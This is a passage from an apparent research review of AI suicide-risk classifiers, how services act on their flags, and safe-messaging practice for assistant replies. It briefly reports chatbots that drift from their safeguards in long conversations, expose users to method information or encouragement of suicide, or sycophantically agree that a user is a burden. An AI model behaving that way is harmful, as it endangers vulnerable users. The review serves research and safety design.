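Few-shot prompting needs posts from very few people, but the developer has to send the same 32 posts, word for word, to the model with every new post it grades, possibly through an AI company's servers. A team should test whether invented or donated examples work as well before using posts this way, since neither study did.

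*Beyond the Flag* found that all the prompted models did much worse on real Reddit posts than on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, where their severity agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. The best methods also differed between the two datasets. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering increased its accuracy on the clinician's sentences from 72.1% to 76.5%, but cut its macro F1 on the Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435. GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, had the best severity agreement on the sentences but ranked near the middle on the Reddit posts.

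A developer who tested only on the clinician's sentences would therefore have chosen a method that does badly on real posts. The method may do worse on these posts because they are longer, which gives the model more chances to drift from the rubric. Longer invented posts might also have exposed the problem, but the developer would have needed some real posts to know how long and messy to make them.

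### Evidence that training still helps

In several other studies, training outperformed prompting by wide margins. In *Reading Between the Signs*, the small open model Llama-3-8B scored an F1 of 0.96 after fine-tuning on posts by adolescents. It scored 0.88 on the hardest test posts, which used suicidal language without disclosing the author's own suicidal thoughts. The best zero-shot prompt reached 0.74 and missed about two-thirds of the suicidal posts (sensitivity 0.34). The prompted model was small, however, and detailed Columbia-scale instructions did no better than a short prompt.

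Shelat and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned model identified the 24 factors in their Reddit posts better than a prompted model with 72 billion parameters, with a macro F1 of 0.642 against 0.404. During training, the team paired each post with the codebook's definition of a factor and had the small model decide whether the definition fitted. This raised its macro F1 from 0.380 to 0.617 without any extra posts. Good codebook definitions may improve a classifier more than another thousand labels would, and they don't expose anyone.

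The same study had discouraging results with substitutes for human labels. Posts labelled by a language model didn't measurably improve the classifier. Of the text generated for the rarest factors, 16.8% opened in a particular way that never occurred in the real posts, so a model could learn to spot the opening instead of the factor. Ghanadian and colleagues had better results with ChatGPT's posts, possibly because a general risk label is easier to imitate than 24 detailed factors.

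Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, used transcripts of calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line instead of posts. The operators had asked callers the Columbia scale's questions, so the labels came from the callers' answers. A large model built for Arabic found none of the high-risk calls in the test set before fine-tuning, and two-thirds of them after fine-tuning on 237 calls.

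That test included only 18 high-risk calls, so two-thirds means 12. The zero-shot score may also understate how well the model did, because the team counted an answer as "no" whenever its software couldn't interpret it. A model that responded to a high-risk call with a cautious paragraph would have been marked as missing it. If that happened, fine-tuning would have improved the score partly by teaching the model to answer in one word.

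Older comparisons between fine-tuned and general models are of limited use now. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, describes small fine-tuned models that beat GPT-4 by 4.8% on mental-health tasks, but developers today can prompt general models that are far better than GPT-4.

Fine-tuning a model on general mental-health text, such as supportive conversations, doesn't necessarily give it practice at grading posts, as training on labelled examples does. According to Krishnan and colleagues' summary, Kalinich and colleagues (2026) tested 127 open models on three sets of synthetic mental-health items that psychiatrists had reviewed, including one on suicidal ideation. Newer and larger models did better, as did models with general training in following instructions. Versions fine-tuned for mental health, medicine or safety did not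 reliably outperform the models they were based on. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) likewise found that specialised models such as SoulChat2 were worse than GPT-4o-mini at identifying crises and judging their severity, and tended to underestimate the risk.

The results are fairly consistent with training mostly teaching a particular dataset's labelling rules. General models have already learned a lot about how people express despair, but not whether this team counts an old attempt or where its psychiatrist draws the line between Ideation and Behavior. A detailed prompt can include some of those rules, and training on enough examples can teach more. But the higher score would then partly measure agreement with the team's conventions, and the classifier may be no better at finding people in danger.

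The university team that wants 50,000 posts from r/SuicideWatch could first find out how many it needs. It could label 500 posts for testing, score several good prompts on them, and then train classifiers on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 other posts. If the classifiers' scores stop improving at 1,000 posts, or never beat the best prompt's score, the team has no good reason to collect the rest.

### When almost everyone is not at risk

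The RallyPoint classifier's precision of 0.64 comes from a test set with roughly ten harmless posts for every suicidal one. The team created that ratio by looking for likely posts. On the site itself, suicidal posts are much rarer, and the same classifier would have lower precision there. The relationship is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

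If 0.15% of cases were truly at risk, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users, the RallyPoint classifier would find 1,275 of the 1,500 at-risk cases in a million. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the other 998,500, or 39,940 cases. The 0.15% is only an illustration, because it comes from a different service and counts users instead of posts.

| Prevalence | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision |
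|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.96 | 11,900 | 39,440 | 23% |
| 0.15% | 0.96 | 1,275 | 39,940 | 3% |
| 0.15% | 0.999 | 1,275 | 999 | 56% |

The prevalence in the first row is the share of self-harm cases among emergency notes at a Melbourne hospital. Sensitivity is assumed to be 0.85 in all three rows, so at a prevalence of 0.15% the classifier misses 225 people whatever its specificity.

Raising specificity from 0.96 to 0.999 eliminates about 39 of every 40 false flags. A developer can do this by requiring a higher probability before the classifier flags anything, but that also lowers sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 0.50, the classifier would find 750 people and miss 750, and its precision would be 43%.

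Another option is to check the flagged posts with a second model. At the prices Krishnan and colleagues report, running Claude Haiku 4.5 on a million posts would cost about $1,050, but running it only on the 41,215 that the RallyPoint classifier flagged would cost about $43. To reach an overall specificity of 0.999, the second model would have to clear 97.5% of the false flags while keeping nearly all the true ones. This is harder than it sounds because the first classifier already got these posts wrong. *Beyond the Flag* did not test this approach because its dataset contains only r/SuicideWatch posts and no ordinary text.

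The calculation is also accurate only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same on ordinary traffic, and they probably wouldn't. Zuromski and colleagues chose posts partly by keyword, so many of the harmless ones in their test discussed mental health. A post about travel plans should be easier to classify as harmless, which would raise specificity on ordinary traffic above 0.96. But keyword selection also favours explicit disclosures, so on ordinary traffic the classifier may miss more people who use none of the expected words.

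A more useful test would start with the number of flagged posts that reviewers can handle. If they can read 200 a day, the team would take a random day's posts, pick the 200 that the classifier scored highest and count how many came from people truly at risk. Krishnan and colleagues are building a dataset with ordinary Reddit posts that would allow this measurement. For now, readers can learn very little about a reviewer's daily work from most published F1 scores. Whether 3% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after a post is flagged.

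### Using a classifier somewhere else

Classifiers often perform worse when they are moved to a new place, even one that does the same work. Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, studied a model that detects self-harm in the short notes nurses and other staff write when patients arrive at an emergency department. Its developers had trained it on notes from a large Melbourne hospital, where the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.85 (1 is perfect, and random guessing would score about 0.014). At a regional hospital in the same state, the area dropped to 0.78.

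Patients at the two hospitals had mostly similar problems, but staff described them differently. Only 213 of the 472 single words that helped predict self-harm at the Melbourne hospital were also useful at the regional one, as were 136 of the 637 three-word phrases. References to relationship breakdown and social stress were more useful at the Melbourne hospital, which had a specialist mental health team in its emergency department, while references to the police were more useful at the regional hospital. The model had partly learned how staff at one hospital wrote their notes. It used TF-IDF, and newer language models may handle changes in wording better, but the study didn't test them.

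Online communities differ from one another far more than hospitals do. On RallyPoint, "died" and "killed" were more typical of harmless posts, because members discuss military history. On a general forum, the same words could be more typical of suicidal posts. On RallyPoint, 91% of the suicidal posts were comments on something another person had written, and 4% were status updates. The opening posts of r/SuicideWatch threads would give a classifier few training examples of disclosures made partway through someone else's conversation.

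Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested did notably worse when given only the suspicious message from a group chat than when also given the surrounding messages. Removing this context hurt performance more than hiding all the words related to suicide.

Conversations with an assistant probably differ even more from forum posts. Li and colleagues argue that datasets from public help-seeking forums miss the hesitant, ambiguous way people express suicidal thoughts in private. Someone posting on r/SuicideWatch has chosen a forum for suicidal people, whereas someone asking an assistant for help with a resignation letter may mention a wish to be dead in passing. Krishnan and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their results apply to chatbots.

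The helpline study is more encouraging about languages. Ma and colleagues machine-translated the Arabic transcripts into English and trained separate models on each version. The best English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and had a macro F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best Arabic model. Translation evidently kept most of the relevant information. But the two results came from different models, and one call could change macro F1 by one or two percentage points. The team also had to discard 29 of 438 calls because the translation was incomplete or garbled, and a working service couldn't ignore those callers. The English models were trained as well as tested on translated calls, so the study doesn't show that a classifier trained on English posts would work on translated Arabic.

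An overall score can also hide failures for particular groups. About 86% of the users in the RallyPoint sample were men, and there were too few suicidal posts to test the classifier separately for women, so it could work much worse for them without anyone noticing. If women wrote about 14% of the suicidal posts in the test set, that would be around 15 posts, and missing one more would lower sensitivity for women by nearly seven percentage points. Veterans were also more common in the sample than on the site as a whole, possibly because serving personnel fear that a disclosure will damage their careers. If serving personnel are less explicit, a classifier trained on veterans' explicit disclosures will miss them more often.

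Fixing this requires more labelled posts from the groups the classifier works worst for, and members of those groups may also be harmed most if someone identifies them. A team can at least avoid claiming that a classifier works for groups whose posts it hasn't been tested on. The team should also retest the classifier about once a year, because slang and membership change.

### Detecting a statement and predicting a suicide

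Everything above is about recognising what a post says. Schafer and colleagues call this classification and distinguish it from prediction, which uses current information to forecast what someone will do later. Newspapers and company announcements often fail to distinguish the two, since "detects suicide risk" could mean either.

The RallyPoint classifier flags a veteran who describes an attempt in his youth and feels well today, because the labellers counted past episodes. The flag is a correct reading of the post but does little to predict his risk next week. Krishnan and colleagues state that their scores measure agreement with a psychiatrist's reading of the text and don't show what happened to anyone who wrote a post. A bereavement or heavy drinking can also change a person's risk within hours, probably before they post again.

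Prediction has a poor record. The large review that found no improvement in 50 years also found that forecasts were only slightly better than chance, as Shelat and colleagues point out. Schafer and colleagues' meta-analysis, which used odds ratios to compare machine learning with established theories of suicide, is more favourable to machine learning. An odds ratio of 1 means a prediction is no better than chance, and higher values mean it separates people better.

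| Outcome | Theories of suicide | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 2.87 | 13.84 |
| Attempt | 1.43 | 99.01 |
| Death | 1.08 | 17.29 |

This comparison favours machine learning because every result for the theories had to come from a study that followed people over time, while the team also accepted machine-learning studies that measured everything at once. Identifying someone who is suicidal today is much easier than predicting who will be suicidal next year. The figure for deaths is also uncertain because it is based on only seven results.

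Even if the odds ratio for deaths is right, a model with that ratio wouldn't be useful for flagging people at risk. Suppose 15 in every 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, and a model with an odds ratio of 17.29 has a specificity of 95%. Its sensitivity would be about 48%, so among a million people it would flag about 71 of the 150 who go on to die and about 50,000 who don't. Roughly one flag in 700 would be correct.

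Collecting more crisis posts won't by itself do much to improve predictions of suicide attempts, because the posts don't show whether their authors later made an attempt. Some donated records do include this information, but there are still too few of them. To learn whether posts can predict attempts, researchers would need to recruit thousands of consenting people and follow them for months or years.

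## Acting on a flag

If 97 of every 100 flags are wrong, a service can still show every flagged user a helpline number, but it can't reasonably send the police to all 100. The more intrusive the response, the more precise the classifier has to be, and the better the evidence should be that the response helps.

### Helpline banners

On Claude.ai, a classifier scans conversations for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it flags one, a banner offers helplines for the user's country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner may also link to a safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Koko, a mental health non-profit, provides the plan and receives nothing from the conversation. If a user dismisses the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours.

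Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That seems right for a banner. A novelist who is flagged by mistake loses only a second or two, though people who often see the banner may stop noticing it.

Less is known about how many people in danger go on to contact a helpline. Koko, then a company running a peer-support app, tested this in 2017. In Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock's *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, software randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups when they joined. Classifiers then screened their posts, and moderators checked the uncertain ones. Together they identified 1,580 users as possibly in crisis.

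All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on using the app. The app asked the treatment group how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The others could choose a reason for their reluctance and read a short response to it. People who feared a police visit, for example, learned that helplines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases.

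Several hours later, the app asked the flagged users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group, or about one extra person for every 11 who got the prompt. But almost 59% of the flagged users never replied. If none of those users tried a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one extra person for every 23.

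The outcome also depends on users' own reports. At the start, 281 people said the classifier was wrong and they weren't in crisis. Of those who answered the follow-up, 40.7% nevertheless reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some had denied a real crisis, but some may have given careless answers later. Morris co-founded Koko, so he had an interest in the result.

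Two later studies adapted the prompt. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues tested it on the website of the Dutch national helpline (*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, 2024). Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues built it into a phone app for a two-week study (*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 2024).

| Study | Who took part | Measure | Result |
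|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | 1,580 app users flagged from their posts; 652 answered the follow-up | Users' reports | 48.9% with the prompt, 39.8% without |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to contact the helpline; 772 finished | Clicks on a helpline link | 33.1% with the prompt, 35.7% without |
| Coppersmith and colleagues | 36 people who reported some suicidal intent and received 221 prompts | Users' reports | Nobody used a service; no control group |

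The Dutch trial is the only one of the three that recorded what people did, and it found no benefit. People who got the prompt said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, so prompts like this may change people's stated intentions more than their behaviour. But the trial differed from Koko's. A self-test, not a classifier, selected its participants, and both groups had to say what was holding them back, which might have encouraged some of the control group to contact the helpline. Coppersmith and colleagues also cite another trial in which a brief automated prompt increased reported use of crisis services.

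The evidence for helplines themselves is better. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that people were generally less distressed after speaking or texting with a counsellor. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) describes interviews with 155 users of the US veterans' crisis line, in which nearly 83% of the suicidal callers said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. But everyone interviewed had a referral to a suicide prevention team, so the interviews probably left out people who hung up early.

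None of the three prompt studies measured suicide attempts. In Spahn and colleagues' review, the only study reporting a change in attempts relied on accounts from worried friends and relatives.

### Changed replies

A flag can also change what an assistant writes. Krishnan and colleagues argue that the response should depend on severity, and match each of their four levels to what a clinician would do. For an Indicator post, making resources available is enough. Ideation calls for a direct conversation, a safety plan and later follow-up. Behavior calls for prompt evaluation, and Attempt is an emergency. A system with only one response will either treat a passive wish to be dead as an emergency or respond too weakly to someone about to act.

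If the invented author sent the 3 a.m. post to an assistant, this scheme would probably lead to a calm conversation, which is what the author asked for. But classifiers often mislabel Ideation posts, and an assistant that mistook this one for Behavior or Attempt might give the panicked reply the author was trying to avoid.

False flags also do more harm when they change the assistant's reply than when they add a banner, because the user can't dismiss the changed reply and may not know what caused it. A student who wants help with an essay on *Hamlet* might get sympathy and a helpline number instead. None of the 24 studies in the review tested whether changing an assistant's reply affects what people do next.

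### Human review

Facebook began using machine learning to find suicidal posts in 2017. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that the system used the post's text, the comments, the time and the day of the week. Comments from friends asking about the person's whereabouts suggested more urgency than offers to talk. Trained staff reviewed the flagged posts and could show the person sources of support or, if the danger seemed imminent, contact local authorities.

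Early versions of Facebook's model flagged more harmless posts than reviewers could handle. Facebook solved this by training on posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged not to be, many of them exaggerated complaints about things like homework. Facebook could identify these posts only because its staff had read them. They worked better as harmless examples than ordinary Facebook posts did, so a team with too many false flags may gain more from text that resembles crisis posts than from thousands more real crisis posts.

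Human review can keep a mistaken flag from leading to greater harm, but it means a stranger reads the message. That matters little for a post on an open forum, but it is an intrusion if the user thought only software would process the conversation.

Reviewers or volunteers can also write to the person directly. Spahn and colleagues describe a project on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used machine learning to find suicidal posts and offered counselling by direct message. About 90% of the people who responded reported suicidal ideation, and 52% had not sought help. In an Israeli project, volunteers replied to suicidal posts on a question-and-answer site. About 70% of the 116 responses were positive and 10% negative. These results are encouraging, but they leave out everyone who did not respond, including anyone the message frightened away.

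### Alerts to people the user knows

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched an app called Samaritans Radar on October 29, 2014, and suspended it nine days later. People signed up to monitor the Twitter accounts they followed. Radar searched those accounts' tweets for words and phrases that might indicate distress. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) presented the app as a second chance to notice a friend's call for help.

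Nobody notified the people who wrote the tweets or asked for their consent, and a subscriber could as easily be a bully or stalker as a friend. A blogger quoted by Responsible Data called it terrifying that anyone could monitor tweets that revealed how vulnerable their author was. Others expected to censor themselves on a site where they had found support. Media reports suggested that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. The charity had tested the app on many people, but most had some connection to the project.

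Samaritans had argued that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, disagreed in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It pointed out that people take an email from Samaritans seriously, so the alert could affect someone in ways the original tweet would not, especially if the person wasn't distressed. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law, although it knew of no complaints of harm. Samaritans apologised, deleted the data and closed the app permanently in March 2015.

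OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that avoids most of these mistakes. An adult user can nominate another adult, who has to accept. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they also see a serious risk, the contact gets a brief notice that self-harm came up, but no part of the chat. The user can remove the contact at any time.

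A false alert could still frighten the contact and embarrass the user, but the user has accepted that risk and chosen who gets the alert. Teenagers have less control, because parents with linked accounts can receive alerts about acute distress. This could be dangerous if the distress is about the parent.

The feature is also least likely to reach people who are hiding their thoughts from everyone they know. The invented author, for instance, probably wouldn't nominate the brother. OpenAI's announcement cites expert guidance that social connection protects people, but it doesn't cite any trial of alerts like these.

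### Emergency calls

An emergency call can save someone who has begun an attempt and whom nobody else can reach. However, a false flag is most dangerous when it leads to an emergency call.

According to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Facebook's monitoring led to about 3,500 reports to emergency responders in a year. That figure doesn't measure how many people benefited. The company wouldn't say how many of the reports were real emergencies or how accurate its system was, arguing that too much detail could help people game it. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described the people reported as people "who needed help". But Advisory Board (2019) reports that a *New York Times* review of four police reports suggested the programme didn't always work as intended.

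Reports from people can also be wrong. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes a woman whom police visited for two hours after an acquaintance mistook song lyrics she had posted for a sign that she was suicidal. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, a law review article, warns that automated prediction could lead to unnecessary confinement, violent encounters with the police and a higher risk of suicide.

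There is little direct evidence on police welfare checks. Shults's *The Peril and Promise of Well-Being Checks* cites a Johns Hopkins study in which these calls were 74% more likely to be associated with a fatal injury than calls where someone had already fired shots. But the study covered police shootings, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary check ends in injury or prevents a suicide attempt.

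The best evidence of harm concerns what can happen after a check. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied people whom physicians had evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* explains that patients were effectively assigned to physicians at random, which let the researchers estimate the effect of hospitalisation in cases where physicians might disagree. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy's *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* reports that in such cases, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months, raising it by 1.0 percentage point from a baseline of 1.1%.

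The result doesn't apply to people who clearly need hospital care, and it doesn't measure the effect of welfare checks. But a service that calls the police about uncertain flags will probably send more of these borderline cases to hospital. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy add in *A Danger to Self and Others* that unwelcome hospitalisation may reduce people's trust in health care, which could make them less willing to seek help again.

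OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Mobile crisis teams could be a better option than police officers. Human Rights Watch reports that every US state had such teams in 2024, but only 28 had any working around the clock. In the other 22, a call made about someone at 3 a.m. might well go to the police.

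### What California requires

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers AI companion chatbots. As Krishnan and colleagues explain, operators must refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services and use evidence-based methods to measure that ideation. They must also report to the state every year from July 1, 2027. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a way to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services.

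California requires operators to report how many referrals they made in the previous year. This number will be hard to interpret, because a large increase could mean that more users are in distress, that the classifier has become more sensitive, or that it is flagging more song lyrics. The state would learn more if operators also had clinicians check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, and reported how many users followed the link to a helpline.

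The requirement for evidence-based measurement also leaves a gap, because an operator could use a classifier that agrees closely with psychiatrists and still have no evidence that its referrals help anyone.

### Whether monitoring deters disclosure

People may not disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm if they expect the police to be called. In the Koko trial, 42.5% of those who were reluctant to use crisis services said they didn't want the police called. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which about 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. Neither figure measures how many people stay silent out of fear, since everyone in the Koko trial had already posted and everyone in the other study had already called.

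The closest evidence comes from research in which participants regularly report their suicidal thoughts by phone. Some may understate those thoughts if they know a high score will lead to a call from the researchers. Coppersmith and colleagues cite a study that looked for this effect and found mixed evidence. But these participants have agreed to discuss suicide, so they are probably less easily deterred than someone who mentions it to an assistant for the first time.

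A company could run the same classifier before and after it announces a new response to flagged posts, to see whether users change how often they disclose suicidal thoughts. It would also need to survey users, because fewer flags could mean that people had stopped disclosing or had switched to vaguer language. If their language had become vaguer, a classifier trained on older posts would miss more disclosures, and the company might mistake the drop in flags for a drop in distress.

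## Applying safe-messaging standards to an assistant's replies

An assistant has to answer a message whether or not a classifier flags it. The obvious standards for its replies are safe-messaging guidelines, which advise on how to communicate about suicide without encouraging it and how to help readers find support. Most of these guidelines are for journalists or people posting on social media, who write for many readers, while an assistant writes for one person who may be in danger.

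### Evidence from news coverage

Safe-messaging guidelines are based mainly on research into the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun et al., 2020) combined 20 studies that compared deaths before and after coverage.

| Coverage | Studies | Change in suicides | 95% interval |
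|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | 14 | 13% more | 8% to 18% more |
| The method the celebrity used | 11 | 30% more by the same method | 18% to 44% more |
| Each additional article on suicide in general | 5 | 0.2% more | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more |

In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, a 13% rise would mean 130 more suicides in the month or so after a celebrity's death. The true effect may be smaller, because the analysis found signs that studies showing a rise were more likely to be published. Results also differ widely between countries. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found a 16.4% rise in South Korea within a day of the reports, while a Japanese study cited in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* found an immediate rise of 4.7%.

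Researchers couldn't randomly assign people to read about a suicide, so something else might have caused some of the deaths. The figure for methods is the most convincing because a recession could raise the number of suicides in the month a celebrity died, but it wouldn't explain why more people used the celebrity's method. The finding on general articles doesn't support the idea that any mention of suicide is dangerous. The risk seems to depend on what the article says. A Canadian study discussed in *Is the narrative the message?* linked more deaths to articles that included methods and to articles that described a suicide as inevitable.

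Stories of coping may do the opposite. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whose friends help him through a suicidal crisis. The evidence comes mostly from randomised trials, which are better at showing cause and effect, but they measured suicidal thoughts, not deaths. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled six trials with 633 vulnerable participants. Those who got a story of recovery had slightly less suicidal ideation afterwards than those who got an unrelated story. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, so the average person in the story group scored lower than roughly 59% of the control group. The trials followed people for four weeks at most. Four of them also measured attitudes to seeking help and found no clear effect.

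The evidence on deaths is observational. Nieman Lab reports that a hopeful song by the rapper Logic about a caller to a suicide helpline was associated with 5.5% fewer suicides, a reduction of about 245.

### What the guidelines ask for

The World Health Organization's media guidance on suicide is the model for many national guidelines. According to Niederkrotenthaler and Braun's team, such guidelines typically advise journalists against glorifying suicide, discussing specific methods or repeatedly covering the same death. They also recommend explaining that mental illness is treatable and suicide is preventable, and telling readers where to get help.

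Samaritans gives British journalists much of the same advice in its media guidelines. It also warns against blaming a suicide on a single cause, such as a lost job, because this can make suicide look like a normal response to a common problem.

The #chatsafe guidelines for young people on social media, from the Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen, are closer to what an assistant needs because they cover replying to someone who may be suicidal as well as posting about oneself. *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* describes a campaign based on these guidelines and reports that young people asked for advice on helping others and for stories by people their age who had got through suicidal thoughts.

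Guidance for AI systems is still at an early stage. The most detailed document, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), describes clinical practice and compares companies' policies, but it doesn't set a standard for replies. It was a primer for a March workshop run by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. The workshop took place at OpenAI's offices and included clinicians and people who had been suicidal. Afterwards, Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* still listed applying clinical guidance to AI conversations as an open problem.

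Other organisations have focused on how companies develop and regulate these systems. UMass Chan Medical School's January 2026 tip sheet, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support*, asks developers to involve people who have experienced suicidal despair. Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* (2026) says the charity is advising technology companies through its Online Excellence Programme. The International Association for Suicide Prevention has a taskforce whose work includes developing guidance for the technology sector, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*. For now, a developer has to combine media guidelines with clinical practice and decide what to do when they conflict.

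### Where public rules fall short

Safe-messaging standards and clinical practice conflict most obviously over methods. A journalist can leave the method out, but a clinician who learns that someone is thinking about suicide needs to know whether the person has a method in mind and can get to it, because the next step may be to put it out of reach. An assistant therefore needs a narrower rule than "never discuss methods". It can ask whether the person has thought about how they would do it and has what they would need, but it must not suggest methods, compare them or correct the person's information about them.

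Media guidelines also deal with a single finished text, while a conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* warns that long conversations have exposed users to information about methods and, in some cases, encouragement of suicide. A conversation can be unacceptable overall even if each reply looks acceptable. For example, an assistant might agree ten times that a user's family treats them unfairly and never ask who else they could talk to.

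Another difference is that a forum post has many potential readers who might notice that its author is in danger, whereas a conversation with an assistant may have none. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Media guidelines have no reason to cover promises of secrecy, but mental health first-aid guidelines advise helpers never to agree to keep a person's suicide plans secret. An assistant shouldn't claim it will tell someone if it can't, but it can help the user decide whom to tell and what to say, so that it isn't the only one who knows.

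Stories of recovery are also difficult for an assistant to use. The trials tested accounts by people who had been through a crisis, and an assistant that wrote "I've been there too" would be lying. It could point to a real person's published account, but a story that a model picks during a conversation may not have the same effect as one that researchers selected for a trial. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm may also take the story as an attempt to change the subject.

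### What clinicians do

Clinicians ask about suicide directly. Evidence suggests that the question does not plant the idea, though many people worry that it could. In a randomised trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues gave half the students a survey that included questions about suicide. Two days later, those students were no more distressed or suicidal than the rest. The trial tested a survey, not an assistant's question, but it undermines the main reason for avoiding the word "suicide".

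Saltz and Leibowicz describe a training programme called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which teaches ordinary people to ask someone about suicide, encourage them to accept help and connect them with it. One person consulted for the primer suggested that chatbots could play this role. The role suits an assistant better than that of therapist because it is limited and ends with another person getting involved.

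The next step is often a safety plan, which clinician and patient write together. In a 2018 study of 1,640 emergency patients at American veterans' hospitals, Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues tested safety plans with follow-up phone calls. Over six months, 3.0% of patients who got both showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who got usual care, or about one fewer for every 44 patients. The hospitals weren't chosen at random, and the calls may explain some of the difference. An assistant can help someone write a plan, but if nobody else knows about it or follows up, it is a weaker version of what the study tested.

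Safety plans usually include making means of suicide harder to reach. The best evidence for this comes from whole countries. David Gunnell and colleagues reported in 2007 that Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell by about half between 1995 and 2005, after the government restricted a few products that people had often used. Other changes may have contributed. Restrictions probably help because many suicidal crises are short, so a delay can be enough to save someone. An assistant could apply this by asking whether a friend could look after something the person might use for a few days. There is much less evidence that such a suggestion works when it comes from software.

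Self-injury without a wish to die calls for a different response. Saltz and Leibowicz describe dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for both self-injury and suicide attempts. Its therapists acknowledge what self-injury does for a person, such as relieving unbearable feelings, and teach other ways to get the same relief, such as paced breathing. An assistant that treats every mention of self-harm as a suicide attempt in progress will miss the chance to offer this kind of help, and may discourage the user from mentioning self-harm again.

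Clinicians also stay with the person until someone else takes over. In a "warm handoff", one professional introduces the patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral. They conclude that an assistant that ends the conversation and displays a crisis number isn't necessarily giving adequate support. When they compared companies' policies in February 2026, nearly all offered crisis resources, but the companies disagreed about whether the model should continue the conversation.

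The assistant should stay in the conversation long enough to find out how serious the danger is and help the person reach someone else, without trying to keep them in the app. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that a safe chatbot would need to be less engaging and less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with whatever the user says. When a patient feels like a burden, a therapist can accept the feeling and then suggest looking at the evidence together. A sycophantic assistant only accepts the feeling, or agrees that the user is a burden.

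Written instructions can apparently produce much of this behaviour. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested two open models on Reddit posts about suicidal ideation. With no instructions, 49.2% of the replies by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, were rated as inattentive. With written guidance, only 0.7% were. Giving the model a classification of the post but no guidance raised the figure to 67.2%. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed the same pattern. A developer who builds an excellent classifier but only passes its output to the assistant could therefore get colder replies. The ratings cover only the text of the replies, not whether anyone would feel better or be safer after reading them.

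### Forum replies as training examples

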